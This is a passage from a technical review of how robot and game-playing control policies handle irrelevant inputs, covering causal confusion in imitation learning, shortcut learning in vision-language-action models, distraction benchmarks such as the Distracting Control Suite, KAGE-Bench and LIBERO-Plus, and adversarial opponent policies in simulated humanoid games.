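The argument about constant inputs carries over exactly to deep networks whose first layer has a separate weight for every input. The gradient for each of these weights is the input multiplied by a signal from the later layers, so an input that is always zero gives a gradient of zero, however many layers follow.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer. If all the training data lie in a linear subspace, the trained network's output can still change steeply in directions perpendicular to it, and the change is steeper when the data occupy fewer dimensions. The theorem covers only the network's output, so it does not show how much return a controller would lose.

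The exact argument doesn't hold for most policies that use a camera, because their first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so the poster's pixels have no separate weights. Filters that training adjusted for the cup and the table also process a new poster, and they may respond to it strongly or hardly at all. The figures for 10,000 inputs are therefore only suggestive for these policies.

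The evidence on overparameterisation is also mixed outside the linear case. Song and colleagues gave standard simulated control tasks 30 signal and 100 noise dimensions and trained small networks on ten levels. Performance on new levels improved noticeably in some tasks, such as balancing a pole and swimming, but not in others. Adding or widening layers often helped, but the effect depended on the task and the activation function.

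In another test, convolutional networks received only the noise part of an LQR problem, so they could do well only by memorising the levels. The smallest network memorised 30 levels but not 50, a second managed two but not five, and the largest failed even with two. A bigger network is evidently not always more prone to this kind of overfitting. But the test does not isolate the effect of size, because the three networks, which had between 600,000 and 823,000 weights, also differed in design.

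Song and colleagues also found the effect in an existing game, *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding progress to the right. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer in the corner, which advances as the agent does. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average score on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The timer was clearly a false cue, but removing it closed only a small part of the gap to 5,000.

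For networks of any kind, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Convergence*, prove a lower bound on the return over all ways of rendering a task, including those absent from training. The bound subtracts a penalty proportional to R, the largest difference in action probabilities that a change of rendering can cause in any state. Lower sensitivity to irrelevant features therefore gives a better guarantee. The guarantee is weak, though, because even at R = 0 the bound still subtracts

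2r_max(1 − Z)/(1 − γ)

where r_max is the size of the largest reward and Z is the share of renderings that training covered. If training covered half of them, this amount equals the highest return that any policy could achieve, so the bound guarantees nothing. Yet a policy with R = 0 has no generalisation gap at all.

### Copying the last action

With the frozen monitor, the false cue failed because something outside the policy changed. In imitation learning, the policy's own actions can make the cue fail. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light, with few errors on recorded drives. When the network drives the car itself, it never starts braking, because it waits for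 a light that comes on only once it brakes.

The gripper shows how well such a cue can fit. An expert who uses a = −0.5x halves the distance at every step. Starting from x = 8, the expert's actions are −4, −2, −1 and so on. After the first step, two rules therefore fit the recordings perfectly:

aₜ = −0.5xₜ and aₜ = 0.5aₜ₋₁

If someone bumps the gripper while it rests at the target, the first rule brings it back, but the second leaves it where it is because the last action was zero. A policy that averaged the two rules would still return to the target, so the harm depends on how heavily the learner relies on the cue.

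de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the observations in five tasks. These were driving a weak car up a hill, controlling a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and playing three Atari games. For comparison, they trained identical networks with random noise in place of the previous action or, in the games, with the original images. All the policies reached almost zero error on demonstrations held out from training. With enough demonstrations, the comparison policies approached the expert's reward. Those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In the game of Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the comparison policies did but scored lower when they played. The usual check on held-out data cannot reveal this fault, because the held-out recordings contain the same false cue.

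They also cite another group's experiment with networks trained to drive in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions did better on held-out data than one without them. But when driving, it needed more interventions on average (2.94, compared with 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49, compared with 3.38), although the collision counts varied widely. This is weaker evidence about irrelevant inputs, because past positions show the car's speed, which matters for driving and may not be clear from a single image.

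Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. In these tests the learner can observe all the variables, so there is no hidden common cause. They argue that ordinary imitation would find the expert's rule if it had unlimited demonstrations covering every situation. They attribute the failure to limited data or a model that cannot represent the expert. The policy's mistakes then affect its later inputs and take it further from the demonstrations. The gripper example supports their point about limited data, since a single recorded bump would distinguish the two rules. They accept that a cause hidden from the learner would lead to failure even with unlimited data.

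Spencer and colleagues also found that ordinary imitation does very well on common benchmarks, which they take as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy to reproduce the problems seen in real driving. Both groups accept that a policy can predict the expert well and still drive badly, so they disagree mainly about the remedy. De Haan and colleagues repaired their policies by finding which inputs to mask, whereas Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to correct for the situations that the policy's own actions produce.

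Practice in the environment does not reliably solve the problem either. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL, an imitation method in which the learner practises until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, overcame the false cue in Hopper after about 1,500 episodes. But *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) later reported that GAIL and all its other comparison methods failed when nuisance inputs were added. The paper's own method, which plans ahead at each decision, was much more robust.

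### Shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Robotics researchers now train them on recordings pooled from many laboratories, but the scale of the data does not remove the problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded episodes. When they instructed each policy to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different part of the pool.

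Xing and colleagues attribute such failures to the structure of the pool. Each laboratory records its own few tasks with its own cameras, so a camera's viewpoint can reveal which task comes next. They consider two sets of recordings that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and assume that task and viewpoint are independent within each set. In the combined data, the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 when each determines the other, is then

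4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and the viewpoints in both sets. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each set, C is 8 and the result is one third. More variety therefore makes the viewpoint a poorer guide to the exact task. But the viewpoint still reveals which set a recording comes from, so the shortcut remains available.

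A second part of their explanation is about which cue a network learns first. Xing and colleagues show that in a linear model starting from zero weights, the first gradient on each input is proportional to its covariance with the correct action, so an input that differs more between the two sets gets a larger gradient. In the gripper example, similarly, if a single input showed x at ten times its size, weight decay would leave 99% of the gain on that input. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ more between laboratories than the instructions do. This could explain why the policies ignored the instruction, but a linear analysis is only suggestive for networks of this size. Xing and colleagues also did not identify which visual cue the three policies relied on.

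Their controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained three types of policy in simulation on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, and tested them with the pairings swapped. Viewpoint is not strictly irrelevant, but the policies had trained on both ranges of viewpoints, and only the combinations were new. When the two ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies failed every swapped test, doing instead the task that had been paired with the viewpoint in training. Wider or closer ranges reduced this behaviour in all three types, including π₀, a model that had already trained on large robot datasets.

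More variety can also lower performance. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate in the swapped tests fell to zero.

Xing and colleagues found the same shortcut on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π₀ on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right one. Both bags were on the table every time. With the cameras swapped, the policy carried out the instruction in only 20% of trials. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The original pairings stayed the same, but the success rate with swapped cameras rose to 75%, and raters who watched the videos no longer saw the policy go for the wrong bag. Each condition had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough, but the improvement is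 large.

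## How much do policies lose when only irrelevant things change?

The experiments in the last section targeted particular false cues, such as a timer or a camera's viewpoint. In broader benchmarks, researchers change the background, the lighting or the surrounding objects, and compare a policy's scores before and after. The losses range from nothing to almost the whole score, partly because policies differ and partly because some of the changes that researchers call distractions are ones the policy has to take into account.

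### Early tests on simulated bodies

The DeepMind Control Suite is a standard set of simulated tasks in which an agent controls a body's joints, for example to make a two-legged figure walk or to swing a ball into a cup. The camera angle, lighting and background never change, so training on its images does not teach agents to ignore these features. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of disturbance, each with adjustable strength, to six of these tasks without changing the physics. It puts frames from real videos in the background, recolours the bodies, and moves the camera.

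Stone and colleagues trained agents on the plain images, then tested them with one disturbance at a time. Without disturbances, the four best methods averaged between 801 and 836 points out of a possible 1,000. All four trained on randomly cropped images, which already gave them mild protection. The top agents lost half their score once the camera's angles could vary by up to 18 degrees and its distance between 0.9 and 1.3 times the original. Recolouring the bodies halved their score only when each colour channel could shift by 60% of its range. The agents were far more sensitive to the background, where blending in a video at less than 10% strength halved their score. Disturbances had the same effect whether they stood still or moved during an episode.

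Of the three changes, only the new background is strictly irrelevant. Recolouring changes the body's pixels but leaves its position and shape visible. Moving the camera changes where things appear in the image. Suppose the camera in the earlier gripper example shifts sideways, so that the image shows x + s instead of x. The old policy now chooses a = −0.5(x + s), and the gripper settles at x = −s, missing the target. To reach the target, the policy has to account for the camera's movement by inferring s from something else in the image, such as where the base of the arm appears.

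Three years later, *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same kinds of disturbance on policies that learn from recordings. The simplest method, which was also the best overall, imitated an expert from a million recorded steps. The recordings contained disturbances, and the tests used new examples of the same kinds, so the scores measure how much a policy loses even after training with disturbances.

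The loss was small for the walking figure, whose policy scored 948 without disturbances, 932 with still ones and 913 with moving ones. The score for a running "cheetah" fell from 861 to 493 with still disturbances and 329 with moving ones, and the score for a humanoid, which has many more joints, fell from 587 to 103 and 82. Policies that received the true joint angles and speeds instead of images scored 960, 890 and 780 on the three tasks. Disturbances cannot affect those policies, so this comparison confirms that the tasks had not become harder. But Ortiz and colleagues changed background, body colour and camera together, so the loss caused by irrelevant changes cannot be separated from the rest.

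Surprisingly, Ortiz and colleagues found that policies that imitated a mediocre humanoid did far better than policies that imitated the expert, scoring 288 with still disturbances and 238 with moving ones. They suggest that the mediocre recordings cover a wider range of situations, so a policy that goes slightly wrong is less likely to end up somewhere entirely unfamiliar. This fits the earlier argument that a small error caused by an irrelevant input can grow into a large one.

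### One visual factor at a time

KAGE-Bench, the video-game benchmark by Cherepanov and colleagues, avoids such mixtures. It consists of 34 pairs of training and test conditions, and the two conditions in a pair differ in exactly one visual setting, so it shows most clearly which changes cause which losses. The agent has to run to the right and jump over gaps and obstacles by choosing from eight button combinations, so this is not continuous control. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network with PPO ten times, for 25 million steps each. The table shows the averages for six groups of changes.

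| What changed | Success, training view | Success, changed view | Loss of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise) | 83% | 11% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the level layout | 86% | 32% | 4.0% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 30.5% |
| Added figures | 81% | 56% | 4.0% |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% | 2.4% |

The last two columns show why the return can hide a failure. An episode counts as a success if the agent covers 490 units of distance, which is nearly the whole level. The agent earns reward for each new stretch of ground and incurs small penalties for jumping, for time and for standing still, but it gets no bonus for finishing, so stopping just short of the end loses few points. When the level layout changed from cyan to red, the average distance fell only from 452 to 434 units, while the success rate fell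 by 54 percentage points. New backgrounds lowered the return about five times as much as the red layout did, but lowered the success rate slightly less.

Success rates also need a baseline. Cherepanov and colleagues report that a fixed rule of moving right and jumping, which ignores the image, completed the level in 59% of episodes. In four of the six groups, the trained agent finished the changed level clearly less often than this rule did. The rule's return was still very low, about −5,000, because every jump costs points.

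Filters and lighting effects alter every pixel, including those of the obstacles, and some destroy information. One filter adds random noise with a standard deviation of 100 to colour values that range from 0 to 255, and even an ideal policy might do worse on such images. But rotating all hues by 180 degrees leaves every shape in place, and this change alone eliminated 98.8% of the agent's successes.

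The averages depend on which pairs are in each group. Cherepanov and colleagues picked the pairs after a trial run with the same type of agent, to include both mild and severe cases, and they warn against treating the order of the groups as universal. They also recorded the best score each training run reached on the test images. This makes the test scores optimistic, because an engineer who didn't already have those images couldn't pick the best moment to stop training.

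### General-purpose robot policies in simulation

Vision-language-action models are usually trained on far more varied images than these agents. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available models and variants on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can of soup. They varied seven factors separately. The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the ten models under the four changes most relevant to this report. The last row gives the average loss over all ten.

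| Model | Unchanged | Background | Light | Object layout | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 16.8 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 4.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 0.3 |
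| Average loss, ten models (points) | | 23.1 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 62.1 |

Background changes, which replace the textures of walls, floors and work surfaces, are irrelevant in the strict sense, and they caused the smallest average loss of the seven factors. The largest losses, averaging 60 points, came from moving the camera and from starting the arm in a different pose, both of which require the policy to respond differently. Fei and colleagues emphasise in their summary that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. That is true of the camera and the starting pose, but it greatly overstates how much a typical model in this group loses when only the background changes.

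Fei and colleagues traced several of these models' robustness to new lighting to a second camera on the robot's wrist. When they blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. New lighting mostly affects the main camera's view, while the close-up from the wrist stays usable. OpenVLA, WorldVLA and a model called Nora, none of which has a wrist camera, lost between 50 and 72 points when the light changed. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with its wrist camera and 27 without it, so wrist cameras account for part of the robustness in the table.

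A policy that moves to a remembered place can also lose little when the wallpaper changes, even though it has not learned which parts of the image matter. When Fei and colleagues moved the target object, success dropped sharply, and they conclude that the models had partly memorised where the targets stood. They also gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and on one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they told the models to pick up a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. A test of irrelevant changes is therefore much more informative alongside a test in which something relevant changes and the policy has to respond.

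The finished benchmark has 10,030 variants of the tasks, and developers of new models often report a single total for it. That total is a poor measure of the effect of irrelevant changes, because only 22% of the variants change the background (1,076) or the light (1,142), according to the breakdown in *DIVA* (2026). Most of the others move the camera, the arm or the objects, degrade the image, or reword the instruction. Still, the benchmark is large enough to give fairly precise results for background changes alone. If each of the 1,076 background variants is run once, the random error on a success rate of 90% is only about two percentage points.

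### Tests on real robots

Tests on real robots are usually far smaller. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports one in which π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, was the baseline for a new method. The robot had two tasks, transferring a cucumber and handing over a flower. In one condition, the experimenters dimmed the white light and switched on a coloured lamp that cycled 1.5 times per second. In another, they covered the tabletop with a checkered cloth, and in a third, they added objects to the scene. The table shows successes in ten trials.

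| Task | Unchanged | Light | Background | Added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber transfer | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Flower handover | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

With so few trials, only large differences mean much. By Fisher's exact test, if the coloured lamp had no effect on the cucumber task, chance would still produce a difference of at least two successes in more than half of such comparisons. A difference as large as the one in the flower task, where successes fell from nine to two, would occur by chance in only about one in 180 comparisons. The tablecloth did not touch the flower, so this is the clearest case here of a current robot policy failing on a real robot because of something irrelevant, although it comes from a single task with a single cloth.

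Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot, varying the tablecloth, the lighting, the number of extra objects (two, four or eight), the target object and its position. Their basic policy was OpenVLA-OFT, trained on 100 demonstrations per task in a simulator where the scene never varied. On the real robot it succeeded in 26.2% of trials at stacking bowls and in at most 5.4% at each of the other four tasks. Going from a simulator to a real robot also changes the physics and the appearance of everything that matters, so these figures don't measure how much the policy loses when only irrelevant things change. And where the policy already failed almost every time, changing the tablecloth could lower its success rate only slightly. Varying the table height or the camera position during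 training helped more than varying backgrounds or lighting, which suggests that geometry was the bigger obstacle, as it was in LIBERO-Plus.

Lighting tests can be severe enough to hide information the policy needs. In *GenPA* (2026), a robot has to move a connector from one port to another with the room lights off and only a phone's LED for light, with 50 trials per condition. *RADAR* (2026) includes underexposed and overexposed images. The correct movements stay the same, but if the image no longer shows the port, we can't tell from a failure whether the policy can ignore irrelevant changes.

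### Clutter

An added object, such as a book on the table, stops being irrelevant once it hides the cup or blocks the arm, just as the poster does when it curls in front of the cup. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) trained its policies on clean tables, then tested them with a red book and a multicoloured toy tower placed at random positions well within the robot's working area. This placement ensures that the camera sees the objects, but it also makes them more likely to get in the way.

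Fei and colleagues' "object layout" column combines adding unfamiliar objects with moving the target, but they also separated the two changes. For five of the ten models, including π₀ and UniVLA, adding objects reduced success only slightly, and moving the target caused most of the drop. The real π₀.₅ robot, however, went from 18 successes in 20 trials to seven when the experimenters added objects. Having a person steer the same arm through the same cluttered scenes would help to explain the difference. If the person also knocked things over, the obstacle would be physical, and if not, the problem would be how the policy processes the image. Ortiz and colleagues' policies that receive joint angles serve as a similar control in simulation.

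An added object's appearance can also confuse a policy. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary objects from objects that resemble the target and from objects of the same kind as the target that differ in some physical property. If a robot is told to put "the spoon" on a towel, a second spoon is irrelevant only if the instruction makes clear which spoon is meant.

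In KAGE-Bench, adding characters drawn from 27 different designs left the agent's success rate unchanged, but adding seven shapes with the same form and colour as the agent eliminated 92% of its successes. The agent saw one image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones, so it may not have been able to reliably tell which of the eight shapes it was controlling. If so, a better-trained policy with the same input could have failed too.

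### Which changes hurt most?

The rankings contradict each other. Background changes did the most damage in the Distracting Control Suite and the least in LIBERO-Plus. Added objects were among the milder changes in KAGE-Bench but the worst for π₀.₅ on the real robot. One reason is that there is no common scale for the strength of different changes. Nobody can say whether an 18-degree camera movement is a larger change than a faint video in the background, so a ranking partly reflects how strong the designers made each change.

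The policies also differ in their earlier training. Stone and colleagues trained their agents from scratch against a single background, while most of the models in LIBERO-Plus started from networks trained on large collections of varied images. Such networks have plausibly learned to handle unfamiliar textures, but not a new relation between positions in the image and movements of the arm. Newer policies show the same pattern. The one proposed in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 93.3% of LIBERO-Plus variants with new backgrounds and 98.3% of those with new lighting, but in only 69.7% of those with a moved camera.

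A new room usually changes the wall, the lamp and the clutter at once, so tests that change one factor at a time may underestimate the combined loss. Stone and colleagues tested this on agents trained with disturbances. In the easiest setting with still disturbances, when only one factor changed, one of their better agents kept 88% of its score under camera changes, 92% under colour changes and 60% under new backgrounds. If these effects multiplied, it would have kept 48% when all three changed together, but it kept 39%. With moving disturbances, the same agent kept 42%, whereas multiplying the separate effects would give 68%.

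Fei and colleagues found the same tendency in OpenVLA-OFT when they combined changes in pairs, with 2,000 runs for each combination. Their measure looks different, because it is a covariance among successful runs, but it amounts to the same comparison. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. The covariance is negative exactly when

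s₁₁/s₀₀ < (s₁₀/s₀₀) · (s₀₁/s₀₀),

that is, when the two changes together leave less than the product of what each leaves alone. It was consistently negative. The pairs included camera shifts and new starting poses, so the result is not specific to irrelevant changes. On the other side, Jin and colleagues cite real-robot experiments by another group in which most pairs of factors showed no compounding, and they relied on that finding when they decided to vary one factor at a time.

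### Do larger models and more varied data help?

In the simplest case, training on more varied backgrounds clearly helps. In KAGE-Bench, an agent trained only on a black background lost 98.9% of its successes when the background became purple, lime or indigo. An agent trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8% with the same new colours. Agents trained on one photograph lost 9.6% with another, and those trained on three photographs had no measurable loss. Training on plain black seems to prepare an agent especially poorly, perhaps because black pixels are always zero, like the constant inputs in the linear example.

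Pretraining on other images is less reliable. Ortiz and colleagues tried DINO, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. They kept its weights fixed and trained a policy on its output to imitate the walking expert. This policy scored 594 without disturbances, 75 with still ones and 33 with moving ones. The network that learned from the recordings alone scored above 900 in all three conditions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DINO, because the images were only 64 pixels wide and had to be padded to 224, but it does show that broad pretraining does not automatically make a policy robust.

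Size alone cannot explain the differences among the vision-language-action models. OpenVLA-OFT is a modified version of OpenVLA built on the same seven-billion-weight language model. Even without the wrist camera, it lost 2.8 points with new backgrounds, while OpenVLA lost 51.2. According to Jin and colleagues, the main modifications are that OpenVLA-OFT predicts several future actions in one pass and outputs continuous values instead of discrete ones. Either change, or the additional training that came with them, may explain the smaller loss.

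Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of π₀ and π₀-fast. Their results support this for image noise, where these two models lost the least of all ten. But with new backgrounds, they lost 15.7 and 17.8 points, three to four times as much as OpenVLA-OFT.

Newer models score higher in simulation. On the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark, Fei and colleagues measured a total success rate of 53.6% for π₀, and 81.4% on the variants with new backgrounds. In *ΔWAM* (2026), π₀.₅ reached 85.7% in total on the same benchmark and more than 94% with new backgrounds. The two groups fine-tuned their models separately, so the newer model may not account for all of the gain. *StarVLA-α* (2026) attributes its policy's robustness to a strong pretrained vision-language model, but it compares complete systems that differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate that cause.

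On the real robot, the same π₀.₅ dropped from 18 successes in 20 trials to nine when the experimenters covered the table with a checkered cloth. The robots, tasks and training data were different, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a high score in the simulator does not guarantee that a policy will still work when the tablecloth changes. The policy proposed in *Ego Guidance* had also learned from videos of people using their hands, which should add variety to its training data. Over all three changes, it succeeded in 22 of 30 cucumber trials, compared with 18 for π₀.₅, but in only four of 30 flower trials, compared with ten.

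## What if another agent chooses the irrelevant input?

The checkered tablecloth wasn't chosen to defeat the robot, but another agent might choose an input for that purpose. In the linear example, an adversary who set every background input did up to 80 times as much damage as a random background. But a pedestrian or a rival robot can't set every input a policy receives. It can only move its own body, and the laws of physics determine the rest.

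### An opponent that never stands up

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an agent can disrupt another agent's policy just by moving its own body. It used existing two-player games between simulated humanoid robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, a player wins if it is still standing after its opponent has fallen. Each policy receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, but no images.

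The policies under attack, which Gleave and colleagues call victims, had learned by self-play, in which two policies train against each other. Here, each policy trained against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues then froze the victims, as developers of safety-critical systems commonly do after validating a policy.

From the attacker's side, a frozen victim is simply part of the environment. If the attacker takes action a_α in state s, the next state follows

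T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with the victim's action a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s),

so finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker needs to play against the victim but does not need to know its weights. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning. One attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

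The resulting adversarial policies did not learn to play well. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker falls to the ground at once and stays there in a contorted position. The runner falls over without being touched, and the blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, which stands up and tackles. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper doesn't stand up either, and it too outperforms normal opponents against most victims.

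In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than the best normal opponents did. A rule change also helped the adversaries. In the original game, a player that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw, but Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss.

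The experiments used competitive games because in other settings a successful attack may not reveal a fault in the policy. A good driver brakes when another car swerves, for example, so a malicious driver can exploit even an optimal driving policy. But in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a runner has no good reason to do badly against a blocker that is lying on the floor.

### The runner that could not see

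An opponent's body is usually relevant. Under the definition used so far, its posture becomes irrelevant only when the opponent is too far away to affect the runner. Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won through the runner's observations or through some physical effect. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values typical of the start of a game, and left the runner's network unchanged. The table shows how often the blocker won.

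| Blocker | Runner observes the blocker | Runner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

The adversarial blocker makes the same kind of movements under the same physics in both columns, but the masked runner, which can't see the blocker, won 99% of games. Hiding the blocker would not help if it won by getting in the way, so the damage must come from the numbers that describe its posture. The first row confirms that these numbers are useful in normal play, because without them the runner loses far more often to a blocker that tackles.

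An ideal reasoner never does worse on average for having more information, because it can always ignore the extra information, but the trained runner could not. Gleave and colleagues conclude that observing more of the environment improves a policy's performance in friendly conditions but makes it easier to attack.

The figures are precise for the policies tested, because each is based on 1,000 games. But only one trained runner was available for You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary came from the best of five training runs. The experiment shows that such failures exist but not how common they are among trained policies, although masking had a similar effect in the other games.

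### Unfamiliar postures did little on their own

A humanoid lying on the floor is also an unusual sight for a runner that trained against standing opponents, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange posture would beat it. They used one opponent that moves at random and another that exerts no force. Both collapse, and both should be off-distribution for the victim, but they won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. Most of these victims could therefore cope with strange opponents that had not been optimised to beat them.

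Kick and Defend is an exception, because the random and motionless opponents won between 30% and 50% of games in some pairings. A kicker can miss regardless of what the goalkeeper does, so we can't tell from these figures how much the unusual posture contributed.

Measurements inside the victims' networks are consistent with this. Gleave and colleagues recorded the outputs of the 128 hidden units while the victim played a normal opponent, and fitted a probability distribution to them. Under this distribution, the outputs recorded against the adversary were the least likely. But those recorded against the random opponent were only slightly more likely, and that opponent almost never won in two of the three humanoid games. In Sumo Humans, the victim's outputs were as unlikely against normal opponents from other training runs as against the random opponent. So unusual activity accompanies the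 failure but doesn't explain why the runner falls.

An attack can also succeed without looking strange. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers with only partial control, where the opponent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε at each step and its normal policy otherwise. In RoboSumo, a similar wrestling game between simulated robots, an attacker with ε = 0.2 changed the distribution of the victim's observations much less than an attacker with full control and the same success rate.

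### How many inputs does an attacker need?

In the linear example, the adversary's advantage over chance grew with the number of inputs. Gleave and colleagues proposed that a trained policy is likewise more vulnerable the more of its observation an attacker controls. They repeated the sumo game with four-legged "ants" in place of humanoids. An ant's joint positions take up 15 numbers in its opponent's observation, compared with 24 for a humanoid's, and the adversaries won far less often.

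This is weak evidence about dimensions, because the two bodies differ in other ways. A two-legged humanoid loses its balance after a small error, while a four-legged ant probably does not. The difference between 15 and 24 inputs is also small. Even if the worst possible error grew in proportion to the number of inputs, it would be only 1.6 times as large for humanoids.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) reports the effect with far fewer inputs. A simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart on its side of a road, while a simulated human walks about on the other side. Neither can cross. The robot observes the exact coordinates of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes each agent is holding. The human's position has no bearing on the robot's task, so this is a purer case of an irrelevant input than the wrestling games. However,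 this is not continuous control, because the robot chooses from six actions, such as moving left or picking up a box.

Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who took random steps, and all five robots scored close to the maximum of 6 points. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. The most damaging one lowered a robot's average return by 126%, to below zero. Returns can be negative because each time step carries a small penalty. In a typical failure, the human stayed near a corner of the map and the robot stopped moving until the episode ended. Some adversaries also worked against robots they had never trained with, occasionally better than the adversaries trained against those robots. An attacker may therefore not need access to the policy it wants to defeat.

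So an attacker does not need a high-dimensional input, although more dimensions may still help. In this experiment, the attack depended on which positions had occurred in training. A human who takes independent random steps rarely gets far, so the robots had little experience of one standing in a corner. Lim and Soh then trained new robots with a human who covered more of the map by walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time. The average returns of these robots against 15 adversaries were between 5.27 and 5.60. The new robots had not learned to disregard the human, at least not in the first layer of their networks, where the weights on the human's position stayed well above zero. Lim and Soh suggest that the robots had instead learned the right response for most positions. But the paper does not make clear whether the 15 adversaries had trained against the new robots. If they had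 trained only against the old ones, their failure is much weaker evidence that the new robots can withstand attack.

### Why self-play did not prevent this

Self-play should in principle produce policies that are hard to exploit, because each player has a constant incentive to find the other's weaknesses. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. If the runner and the normal blocker it trained with had reached one, no other blocker could have won more than the normal blocker's 47% of games against that runner. The adversary won 86%, so they were not in equilibrium.

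The masked runner's results help explain how this weakness could remain after so much training. The normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, the masked runner almost always beats the adversarial blocker, and the adversarial blocker usually beats the runner that can see, which is roughly even with the normal blocker. As in rock-paper-scissors, these agents can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A policy that keeps beating its recent opponents may therefore not be improving against opponents in general, and self-play only supplies opponents that are trying to win by similar means.

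Self-play can also settle into a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player. The adversary started from random weights and did not have to learn the blocker's usual strategy first, so it could find a very different one.

Training may also never settle. Suppose the victim chooses a number x, the attacker chooses a number y, and the victim's payoff is xy. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so they spiral away from the equilibrium. If y is instead limited to the range from −1 to 1, and the attacker finds its best reply before each of the victim's steps, the attacker chooses −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. The victim's payoff is then −|x|, and each of its steps moves x towards zero until x is within one step of zero.

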